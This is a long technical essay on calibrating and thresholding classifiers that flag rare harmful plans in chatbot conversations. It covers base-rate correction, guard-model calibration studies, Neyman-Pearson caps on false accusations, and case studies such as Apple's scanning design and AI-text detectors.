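Suppose a detector scores the usual million conversations, ten of which contain real plans. It gives 100 conversations a score of 0.97, and five of those contain plans. It gives the other 999,900 a score of 0.000005, which is accurate because they contain the other five plans.

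Only 5% of the conversations scored 0.97 are harmful, so anyone who relied on that score would be badly misled. Yet the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.0092%, which would look excellent in a report. The gap of 92 percentage points applies to one conversation in 10,000, so it adds 0.0092 percentage points to the ECE, and the other conversations add nothing.

| System | ECE | Brier score | Real plans in its top 100 |
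|---|---|---|---|
| The detector as it stands | 0.000092 | 0.0000944 | 5 |
| The same detector with 0.97 corrected to 0.05 | 0 | 0.0000098 | 5 |
| Every conversation scored at the base rate, 0.00001 | 0 | 0.0000100 | no ranking |

The system in the last row is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every conversation the same score. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is about one-ninth of the original detector's, even though the original detector puts half of all the plans into a list of 100. Correcting the 0.97 to 0.05 gives the detector the better Brier score, but only by 2.5%. Both measures mostly reflect the harmless conversations that are easy to classify.

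This happens with real data too. *TCE* (2023) compared calibration measures on severely imbalanced datasets. On one of them, several models had ECEs small enough to suggest good calibration, but a measure based on statistical tests indicated that none of the models was well calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists related weaknesses of ECE, including that it depends on the scale of the probabilities and that bins with few cases give very noisy estimates. For rare harms, the nearly empty bins are those with the highest scores, where the threshold is.

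Rarity can also make the scores worse. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found that a standard kind of linear classifier predicts more inflated probabilities as one class gets rarer. A more useful check than ECE is to take the cases that score near or above the proposed threshold and compare their average score with the share that were harmful. In the example above, the average score would be 97% and the harmful share 5%.

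### Correcting for the base rate

Developers usually train detectors on data with a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic, often about half. A detector can be perfectly calibrated on that data and still be badly miscalibrated on real traffic.

The correction follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds of harm are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio depends only on how the evidence is distributed within each class, so it carries over to a new base rate. We divide out the old prior odds and multiply by the new ones:

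new odds = old odds × [π(use) / (1 − π(use))] ÷ [π(training) / (1 − π(training))]

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and innocent conversations gives a conversation a 99% probability of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. Dividing by the training odds of 1 to 1 leaves those odds unchanged. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful when the detector is in use, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by these gives odds of harm of 99 to 99,999, a probability of roughly 0.1%.

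| Score after half-and-half training | Probability if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Probability if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 99% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 9% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 50% |
| 99.99995% | 99.95% | 95% |

If intervening is worthwhile at a probability of 1%, this detector's threshold at the lower base rate should be 99.9%. A company that wanted to be 95% sure before intervening would need a score of 99.99995%. Many models can't represent that score, because the widely used 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between about 0.996 and 1. It is safer to store the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out the top scores. On that scale, correcting this detector's score for the lower base rate means subtracting about 11.5.

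Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the same correction for any number of classes. They assume that only the mix of classes changes, while the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. They add that this holds when people choose the training examples by class alone.

Safety datasets often don't meet that condition. Their innocent examples may include many prompts that researchers wrote to look dangerous, such as questions about killing a mosquito. Real innocent traffic contains far fewer of these, so a high score is stronger evidence of harm in real traffic than it was in training, and the corrected probability will be too low. If the innocent training examples were mostly recipes and the real traffic includes crime novelists, the corrected probability will be too high. The harmful examples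 are a problem too, because a threat that a paid tester invents may not read much like a real one.

The correction also needs the base rate in use, which nobody knows exactly. Saerens and his co-authors estimate it from unlabelled cases. They start with the training base rate, correct every score with it, take the average corrected score as the new base rate and repeat until the estimate settles. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of cases from each class. When the true rate was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%, and correcting the scores with the estimated rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate. The estimate is good enough when the true rate is 10%, but with ten plans in a million conversations, an error of even a tenth of a percentage point would be a hundred times the rate the company wants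 to estimate.

### How well calibrated are AI safety classifiers?

Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Their scores usually come from the probabilities the model assigns to those two words, rescaled to add up to 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the scores of nine guard models can be trusted as probabilities, using 12 public benchmarks.

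The guard models' confidence scores mostly didn't match their accuracy. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 14.4% on users' prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on chatbots' replies, for MD-Judge. On one benchmark, most verdicts from WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard had a confidence above 90%. On jailbreak prompts, which are worded to slip past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration error also depended on which chatbot had written the text. WildGuard's ECE on replies to jailbreaks was 9.2% when the replies came from Qwen and 37.3% when they came from Koala, so one correction for all chatbots would not have worked.

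Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same 1,400 or so items from seven benchmarks, about half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign items, which is much more revealing than the overall figure:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign items flagged | 85% | 10% |
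| Harmful items missed | 8% | 54% |
| ECE on all items | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| ECE on harmful items | 0.030 | 0.310 |
| ECE on benign items | 0.730 | 0.063 |

Nearly all real traffic is benign, so if a company's benign conversations resembled those in the benchmarks, it would measure something close to the last row. Llama's ECE would double, while OLMo's would halve to about 6%, even though OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with the guard models' known training data, the guards had an average ECE of 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. But one guard, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items.

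*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) also found that a guard can rank texts well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average AUPRC of the 13 guards tested, 0.941, but an ECE of 0.138. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had a slightly lower AUPRC of 0.927 and the lowest ECE, 0.0875. An ordinary guard predicts the label from the text. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them back in, once under the label "unsafe" and once under "safe". The difference between the two resulting log-probabilities is an estimated log likelihood ratio.

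A score of this kind suits rare harms because a user can adjust it to any base rate by adding the log prior odds. The published probabilities assume equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so they need that adjustment before anyone sets a threshold on them as probabilities. LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated overall than Llama Guard 3 and 4, but worse on the test that most resembles real traffic, a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Its expected calibration error on that test was 0.15, against about 0.07 for the two Llama Guard models.

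Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a guard from the start to estimate the probability that a chatbot's full reply will be unsafe, given its first few words. To get training targets, they let the chatbot finish each reply 16 times, had a judge model label the results and used the share labelled unsafe. Across nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, ProbGuard's average Brier score was 79.6% lower than the best baseline's, and its ECE was 71.9% lower.

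Those are large improvements, but the comparison somewhat favors ProbGuard because it was tested on agreement with the same sort of targets it had trained on. The method also doesn't transfer to dangerous users, because it relies on restarting a chatbot's reply 16 times, and a company can't rerun a person's next month to count the attacks. A share out of 16 also moves in steps of 6.25 percentage points, which is far too coarse when the base rate is 0.001%.

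None of these tests comes close to that base rate. Safety-Flag has about 700 benign items, which is enough to show that a model is badly overconfident but too few to check whether a score of 99.999% is accurate. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because one can't simply read the services' scores as probabilities. OpenAI publishes an AUPRC for each category of its moderation model (0.875 for violence) but no measure of calibration, so a developer who applies the cost rule to those scores has to guess whether they are accurate probabilities.

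### Confidence that a language model states in words

An instruction such as "report the user only if you are 95% sure" does not use a score. It relies on the model to estimate its own confidence sensibly and act on that estimate.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. That nine-point gap understates the errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel in the average. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the models were underconfident,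 at 80.5% against 92.0%. Stated confidence fell too little as the task got harder. Recognising a planned attack from a conversation is presumably a hard task, so models are likely to be overconfident at it.

Newer and larger models often do better, but not always. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models tested.

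Reasoning can accompany either more or less accurate confidence scores. In the study by Michael and colleagues, stated confidence tracked the true probability of success much more closely in reasoning models (average correlation 0.94) than in other models (0.48). Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that asking a model to reason through a problem and state its confidence at the same time made calibration worse. Both results can be true because the first study compares kinds of model and the second compares prompts. Miao and Ungar also found that a model's internal signal for whether an answer is right was separate from the signal for the confidence it states. A model can therefore hold useful information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating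 Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks after training models to use a wider range of confidence values.

Even a model with good confidence estimates may not apply the threshold as written. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told the model Gemma 27B to answer a question only if its confidence passed a stated threshold. It responded to the instruction, but weighted its own confidence only about two thirds as heavily as the threshold. Without a stated threshold, it declined to answer when its confidence fell below about 39%. Declining a quiz question is very different from reporting a user, but a company that writes "95%" into a prompt shouldn't assume that the model will act at 95%.

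Stated confidence is also coarse. On the age-at-death task, 91% of the numbers from non-reasoning models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of five. In Hu's tests, confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than the probabilities behind the labels for all six general-purpose models, but it was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

When the base rate is very low, a model with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Suppose that ten in a million conversations involve a real plan to cause harm, and that the model reports at least 95% confidence of such a plan in all ten and in one of every 10,000 innocent conversations. That makes about 100 innocent people and ten planners, so these judgments are right about 9% of the time. For them to be right 95% of the time, the model could make this mistake only about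 once in 1.9 million innocent conversations. Tests on 200 or even several thousand quiz questions can't show that a model's error rate is that low.

### Repairs, and the shortage of harmful cases

The standard repairs leave the detector alone and relabel its scores, using a separate set of cases with known outcomes.

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Hu's best temperatures ran from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and at a temperature of 9 a score of 99% becomes about 62%. Platt scaling also stretches or shrinks the log odds, but then adds a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, merging neighbouring groups of cases wherever the share of harmful ones would otherwise fall as the score rises.

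In Hu's study, temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It helped much less in Liu and colleagues' study, which fitted the temperature on one benchmark and used it on the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, while MD-Judge's on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The results probably differ because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on random halves of the same pool of items. A company that fits its correction on public benchmarks will, like Liu and colleagues, be applying it to data from a different source.

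Temperature scaling also can't correct for the base rate, which is a problem when harms are rare. If a model was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, a score of 50% should drop to the base rate of 0.001%, but it stays at 50% at any temperature. Temperature scaling can even raise the scores of innocent people. At OLMo's temperature of 2.7, a 0.1% probability of harm becomes about 7%. *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* (2023) reports a case where temperature scaling made a model's miscalibration on the rare class worse. Platt scaling can correct for the base rate because it adds a constant to the log odds, which can supply the needed shift of 11.5.

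Some poor calibration is avoidable. Developers often duplicate or synthesise rare examples to balance the training data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) identifies this practice as a cause of poor calibration in models built from decision trees. In 2001, Elkan advised against rebalancing for two standard kinds of classifier and recommended training on the data as they are, then applying the costs of errors afterwards.

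The harder problem is that every repair needs harmful cases with high scores, and there are hardly any. In the earlier example, 100 conversations per million scored 0.97, and five of those contained plans. The company could relabel 0.97 as 5%, but with only five such cases in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If the cost rule puts the threshold at 4%, the company can't tell whether the true rate is above or below it.

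Isotonic regression does worst here. If the highest-scoring case in the calibration set is harmful, the top step of the fitted curve is 100%, and every later conversation that scores as high gets a probability of 100% because of that one example. Platt scaling avoids this by assuming a smooth curve, but the many ordinary cases largely determine its slope, and small errors in the slope matter more at high scores. For example, a conversation with log odds of 14 on half-and-half data has a 92% probability of harm after the base-rate correction. If the true slope is 10% lower than the fitted one, the correct probability is 75%, and if it is 20% lower, 42%. A calibration set with only a handful of harmful cases is too small to distinguish between these slopes.

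### When an uncalibrated score is good enough

A threshold stated as a probability means nothing if the score is uncalibrated. "Report above 95%" and "intervene above the ratio of the harms from each kind of error" both depend on the score being an accurate probability, and so does a note telling a human reviewer that a user is 97% likely to be dangerous.

A confidence score need not be a calibrated probability if a company sets the threshold from the scores of known innocents, for instance by choosing the score that only one innocent conversation in 100,000 exceeds. Such a threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so applying the same strictly increasing transformation to the scores and the threshold leaves the same people flagged. Hu's temperature scaling, for instance, changed no verdicts. Elkan made a similar point about naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to rank cases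 correctly even though its probabilities are usually far too extreme. He suggested finding its threshold by experiment.

Rounding turns different scores into equal ones, so it is not a strictly increasing transformation. Suppose a language model outputs "95%" for one innocent conversation in 1,000 and never outputs anything higher. The company can flag all of those conversations or none of them, so it cannot reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Isotonic regression creates the same ties wherever its fitted curve is flat. A company that wants both a strict false positive rate and readable probabilities should therefore set the threshold on the raw score and use the calibrated score only to describe the cases that pass.

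## How can false accusations be capped while catching as many harms as possible?

A company can cap false accusations by deciding what share of innocent cases it is willing to flag, then looking for the rule that catches the most harm within that limit. If it sets the threshold from the scores of cases known to be innocent, it needs neither calibrated probabilities nor agreement on how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed harm. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the ideal version of this problem in 1933. In practice, the company has only a limited sample of innocent cases. If it picks the threshold that flags exactly the allowed share of that sample, the share flagged among all innocent cases will exceed the limit about half the time.

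### The best rule under a cap

With α for the cap, the problem is:

maximise recall, subject to false positive rate ≤ α

The Neyman-Pearson lemma solves it using the likelihood ratio of each conversation *x*, which is how much more common such a conversation is among harmful cases than among innocent ones:

L(*x*) = probability of *x* among harmful cases / probability of *x* among innocent cases

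The best rule flags every conversation whose likelihood ratio L(*x*) is above a cutoff *k* and none below it, with *k* set so that the false positive rate reaches α. If many conversations have a ratio of exactly *k*, the rule flags a random fraction of them, chosen to make the false positive rate equal α.

Suppose that conversations come in only four kinds and that the cap is 0.001%:

| Kind of conversation | Share of harmful cases | Share of innocent cases | Likelihood ratio |
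|---|---|---|---|
| Names a target and a date | 30% | 0.0004% | 75,000 |
| Mentions a weapon and a grievance | 20% | 0.0006% | 33,333 |
| Praises a past attacker | 25% | 0.001% | 25,000 |
| Anything else | 25% | 99.998% | 0.25 |

Flagging the top two kinds of conversation, target-and-date and weapon-and-grievance, uses up the cap exactly and gives a recall of 50%. Replacing the weapon-and-grievance conversations with praise for an attacker would lower recall to 45%. Praise is more common than weapon-and-grievance among real plans, but it is also more common among innocent people, so the company could flag only 60% of it before reaching the cap.

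The same reasoning proves the lemma. A rival rule has to leave out some conversations that the lemma's rule flags, and it may flag others instead. Every conversation it leaves out has a ratio of at least *k*, so the omissions lower recall by at least *k* times the drop in the false positive rate. Every conversation it adds has a ratio of at most *k*, so the additions raise recall by at most *k* times the rise in the false positive rate. That rise can't exceed the drop without breaking the cap, so the rival rule can't have higher recall.

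Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, point out that nobody can compute this rule because it requires the true distributions of harmful and innocent cases. A detector's score has to stand in for the likelihood ratio. A score that ranks cases differently from that ratio lowers recall, but the company can still keep to the cap if it chooses the threshold properly.

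### The price that a cap implies

A cap on false accusations implies costs even though it doesn't specify any. Feng and colleagues compare three approaches and show that, in the ideal case, each applies a threshold to the same quantity, the probability of harm. Minimising total errors sets the threshold at 50%, and minimising expected cost sets it at the ratio given by the costs. Under a Neyman-Pearson cap, the threshold depends on the distribution of the data, so nobody knows it beforehand.

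Suppose that a cap leads to a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 1,000. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 99,999, so the last case that the system admits has odds of 1,000 to 99,999. That is a probability of about 1%. Under the cost-based rule, a threshold of 1% makes sense only if a missed harm is about 100 times as bad as a false accusation. In general, with π for the base rate:

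implied cost of a missed harm, counted in false accusations = (1 − π) / (π*k*)

Using the same cutoff means accepting about 10 false accusations if one case in 10,000 is harmful, and about 1,000 if one in a million is.

In the four-kind example, at a base rate of one in 100,000, the weapon-and-grievance conversations contain three innocent people for every real plan, and the praise conversations contain four. A company that flags only the first of these two kinds treats a missed plan as between three and four times as bad as a false accusation. That ratio seems very low for a planned killing, even if the accusation means a police visit. The average over all flags, two innocent people per plan, doesn't show this ratio.

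### Why the obvious threshold breaks the cap

Suppose a company has scores for 1,000 innocent conversations and wants a false positive rate of at most 1%. If it sets the threshold so that exactly ten of them exceed it, there is a 58% chance that the true rate will be above 1%. This is because the 1,000 conversations are only a sample, and if they happen to include fewer high-scoring conversations than usual, the threshold will be too low.

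Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem with a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and for each dataset chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured false positive rate at or below 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had an actual false positive rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

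Reusing the training data to enforce the cap makes it harder to meet. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, shows that a standard way of fitting a classifier under a cap produces a false-accusation rate above the cap, even on average. Huang attributes this to over-optimism, the tendency of a model to perform better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

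#### The order-statistic algorithm

Tong and his co-authors' remedy works with any detector that produces a score:

1. Split the known innocents at random into two halves. Train the detector on one half together with the harmful cases.
2. Score the other half, which has *n* innocents, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank *k* from 1 to *n*, calculate the chance that a threshold at the *k*-th score would break the cap.
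4. Take the lowest rank at which this chance is no more than δ, the risk of a breach that the company will tolerate, and flag any new case that scores above it.

Step 3 uses a binomial formula:

chance of a breach ≤ sum from *j* = *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*)

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The ideal threshold is the score that a share α of all innocents exceed. The chosen threshold breaks the cap only if it falls below the ideal one, which happens only if at least *k* of the *n* sampled innocents score below the ideal threshold. Each of them does so with probability 1 − α, and the formula adds up the chances that *k* or more do. It requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

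With 1,000 held-out innocents and a cap of 1%, the results are:

| Innocents above the threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 46% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 22% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

A company that tolerates a 5% risk of a breach can therefore let only four innocents score above the threshold, not ten. This sacrifices some recall, because the true rate of false accusations will on average be about half of what the cap allows. The loss shrinks as the number of innocents grows. With 100,000, about 950 could score above the threshold, out of the 1,000 that the cap nominally allows.

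*How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (Simić, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds only on average. Each new conversation gets a p-value, the share of known innocent conversations that score at least as high, and the system flags it if the p-value is α or less. With 1,000 innocent conversations and a 1% cap on false accusations, this allows ten of them to score above the threshold, and the average rate can reach 1.1%. An older version, which Simić also describes, counts the new conversation as one of the innocent ones. That allows only nine above the threshold and keeps the average just under 1%. Even so, an average is a weak guarantee for the people being monitored, because a company draws its sample only once. With nine innocent conversations above the threshold, it has a 46% chance of exceeding the cap.

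### How many innocents a cap requires

The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest innocent score in the sample. The chance that even this one breaks the cap is (1 − α)^*n*, so the company needs enough innocents to bring that figure down to δ:

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Cap on the false positive rate | Fewest held-out innocents, at a 5% risk of breach |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
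| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The minimum number of innocent cases needed to set the threshold is roughly three divided by the cap. With that few, the threshold has to sit at the highest innocent score, which leaves about two thirds of the cap unused on average. For a cap of 0.001%, a million innocent cases would allow four to score above the threshold, the same number that 1,000 cases allow for a cap of 1%.

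A large company can easily collect 300,000 conversations, but confirming that all of them are innocent is much harder. A company with too few confirmed innocent conversations could instead assume a shape for the scores. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) deals with parametric models and sample size requirements, according to its subtitle, and Simić describes a method of this kind that assumes bell-shaped data in both classes. This may work well at a cap of 1%, but a cap of 0.001% requires extrapolating to more than four standard deviations from the average, using cases that nearly all lie within three. If the real scores followed a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is hard to tell from a bell curve in a sample of 1,000, the same threshold would flag about 0.006% of innocent conversations, six times the cap.

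Tong and his co-authors also warn that the guarantee assumes the innocent conversations are independent and come from the same distribution. Conversations from one user are not independent. If a single crime novelist supplied 200 of the 1,000 innocent conversations, the sample would overrepresent that novelist and contain less information about everyone else. Drawing one conversation per user avoids this. The sample must also resemble the traffic that the system will later monitor, and the guarantee does not protect against someone who plants evidence.

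### What exactly to cap

So far the cap has applied to innocent conversations. A user might care more about the chance of being accused in a year, a police force about the number of reports it receives, and a judge about how many of the accused are innocent.

An innocent person who has *m* conversations a year, each with an independent false positive rate *f*, has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m* chance of being flagged at least once that year. At 3,000 conversations a year and a false positive rate of 0.001%, that chance is about 3%, or about 30,000 of every million innocent heavy users. To lower it to 0.01%, the company would need a false positive rate of about one in 30 million conversations, and would have to hold out about 90 million innocent conversations to certify that rate. In reality, false positives cluster on users such as novelists and historians, so fewer people get flagged than the formula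 predicts, but a small number get flagged repeatedly.

A cap on the total number of accusations is the easiest to check, because it needs no labels. At 100 million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 0.001% means about 1,000 innocent conversations are flagged daily. If traffic doubles, a company with a fixed total has to halve the share of conversations it flags. A fixed total also works badly in a crisis, because a wave of real threats fills the quota and pushes the threshold up.

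A cap on the share of accused people who are innocent doesn't protect innocent people as a group, even though it seems closest to what people mean by fairness. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, explain that this share can be small even when the system accuses a large proportion of innocent people. For example, if 95% of a group is guilty, a system that accuses everyone accuses every innocent person, yet only 5% of the accused are innocent.

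When harm is rare, the opposite happens. Detector A from the earlier comparison, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.001%, flags very few innocents, yet they can make up most of the accused:

| | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 100,000 harmful | 1 in a million harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent conversations flagged per million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly chance for an innocent person with 3,000 conversations | 3% | 3% | 3% |
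| All conversations flagged per million | 60 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Share of flagged conversations that are innocent | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| False positive rate needed to bring that share down to 10% | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 18 million |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that recall stays at 50% as the threshold rises. The first two rows don't change with the base rate, so a company can certify the false positive rate using data from innocent people alone. It seems sensible to start from each innocent person's yearly chance of being flagged, convert it to a rate per conversation and cap that rate. Before using a flag to accuse anyone, the company would still have to estimate separately what share of flags fall on innocent people, because at a base rate of one in a million this detector meets its cap and 95% of its flags are wrong.

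### Mislabelled innocents and undecided cases

Suppose a company takes a million random conversations and treats them all as innocent. At a base rate of one in 100,000, about ten of them will contain real plans. Suppose also that an excellent detector gives those ten the highest scores. Under a 0.001% cap on false accusations, the algorithm lets four conversations score above the threshold, and all four contain real plans. The threshold therefore falls among the scores of the real plans, and the system catches only about 45% of future ones. A lower threshold could have caught nearly all of them without flagging any innocent conversation in the sample.

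Labeling mistakes of this kind don't break the cap on false accusations, but they make the system catch fewer harms than it could. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites earlier work by Yao and colleagues, which found that ignoring wrong labels made the control of false positives too strict and raised the number of misses. Yao's correction requires the company to know how often its labels are wrong, which it rarely does.

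Label error rates can't always be worked out from the data. Zhang and his co-authors give an example in which two different explanations produce exactly the same observations. The explanations have different label error rates, and in one of them the harmful cases look a little more like innocent ones. To tell them apart, Zhang and his co-authors assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of chosen features of the data. This lets them estimate the error rates from the noisy labels alone, and in their experiments the resulting classifiers did nearly as well as ones that were given the truth.

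They also assume that labelling mistakes depend only on whether a case is truly harmful, not on what it contains. This is doubtful for violence monitoring, because a reviewer is far more likely to misread a dark joke or a vague threat than a request for a recipe, and the ambiguous cases are the ones near the threshold. Having people check the few hundred highest-scoring conversations in the sample would probably be safer, since only those determine the threshold.

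#### Capping both errors by leaving cases undecided

Capping false accusations does not limit the number of missed harms. If the scores of harmful and innocent cases overlap a lot, no threshold can keep both error rates low. A system that is allowed to leave some cases undecided can keep both low, and a chatbot company would naturally send those cases to a human reviewer.

In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) learn one region that contains nearly all innocent cases and another that contains nearly all harmful ones. A case in only one region gets that region's label, and a case in both stays undecided. They try to minimize the overlap while capping the share of its own class that each region misses. They prove that the excess of undecided cases over the ideal number shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size,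 so halving it takes about four times as much data. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Their basic method meets each cap only up to a margin that depends on the number of examples in that class. With ten known plans, the margin on missed harms would be too wide to be useful.

Rava and Gang use two thresholds on an ordinary score and give no verdict on the cases between them. They measure errors as a share of the cases that got a verdict, so a system can't look accurate merely by leaving cases undecided. Their procedure tests every pair of thresholds on held-out cases from both classes, then combines the pairs that pass to leave as few cases undecided as possible. The error guarantee covers all the pairs at once, so searching among them doesn't invalidate it. It also holds if the base rate changes, provided the cases within each class stay the same.

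In a simulation with two bell curves whose averages were two standard deviations apart, they capped both errors at 10%. Their method left 42.2% of cases undecided, compared with 19.4% for an ideal rule that knew the distributions. At three standard deviations, their method left only 1.7% undecided. Across all their simulations, at least one of the two errors exceeded its cap in at most 0.54% of runs, well below the 5% they allowed. They also tested the method on the COMPAS reoffending data, with a 25% target for both errors. Tong and colleagues' algorithm kept only the capped error below the target, and the other error was well above it. When cases could be left undecided, both errors were typically below 25%.

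For rare harms, the difficulty is finding enough harmful cases. By the same minimum-sample formula, certifying that a system misses at most 10% of real plans, with a 5% risk of being wrong, takes at least 29 held-out plans. If there are ten plans in every million conversations, the company would have to find every plan in about 2.9 million conversations to collect that many. Reviewers would also have to handle the undecided cases, and if the system left even 0.1% of conversations undecided, they would have 1,000 to review in every million.

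### Caps in actual use

#### Apple's one in a trillion

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse in photos that users upload to iCloud. Apple later abandoned the design, but it remains one of the clearest examples of a company choosing a cap on false accusations first and deriving the threshold from it. Apple required the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion.

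Apple could not have measured such a rate, because by the rule of three that would take about three trillion innocent accounts. Instead it measured false matches on single images and required several matches before flagging an account. The matching software produced three false matches in a test on 100 million ordinary photos, and none in a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. Apple then assumed a rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times the rate in the first test, though Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. It also assumed a photo library larger than any real one, and arrived at a threshold of 30 matches. Human reviewers would have checked the matching images before Apple disabled an account and reported it.

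The arithmetic is correct if false matches are independent. At a false-match rate of one in a million per photo, a threshold of one match would falsely flag about 10% of innocent libraries of 100,000 photos. With a threshold of 30 matches, the chance of a false flag stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.8 million photos.

The weak point of requiring 30 matches is the assumption that false matches are independent. Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* objects that outsiders know nothing about the 100 million test photos and that the software may not treat all images alike. A library of 30,000 photos of a kind that falsely matches once in a thousand would produce about 30 false matches on average. The problem would be worse for a chatbot company, because a novelist whose chapter sets off the detector today will probably set it off again tomorrow. Requiring 30 flags would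 also miss someone who discusses a plan only once.

#### Policy caps for AI-text detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that institutions choose a "policy cap" before they choose a detector. The cap is the highest rate of false accusations that a school or employer will accept (Chicago Booth, *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*). The institution then sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap. This is useful because companies don't disclose how they set their own thresholds, and a score of 0.9 from one detector doesn't mean the same as 0.9 from another.

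One study compared four detectors on 1,992 texts by people and matching texts by four AI models, capping false positives at rates from 0.01% to 5%. At the 0.01% cap, the detector Pangram missed only about 1% of the AI texts from most models. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did poorly at that cap but much better at a 1% cap. RoBERTa, an open-source detector, missed most AI texts at every cap.

The comparison is useful, but 1,992 human texts are too few to test a cap of 0.01%. To meet that cap, a detector must flag none of them, and even that result would establish only that its true false accusation rate is probably below 0.15%, which is 15 times the cap. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would have taken about 30,000 texts. At a cap of 1%, Pangram's measured rate was exactly 1%, so the odds are roughly even that its true rate is above the cap.

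Jabarian and Imas call false positive caps of 0.5% to 1% reasonable. At 0.5%, a university with 30,000 students who each submit 20 essays a year would wrongly flag about 3,000 essays a year. If the errors were independent, an honest student would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false flag each year. That risk seems far too high if a flag leads to a misconduct charge, but it may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a conversation with the teacher.

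#### Refusal rates in Anthropic's classifiers

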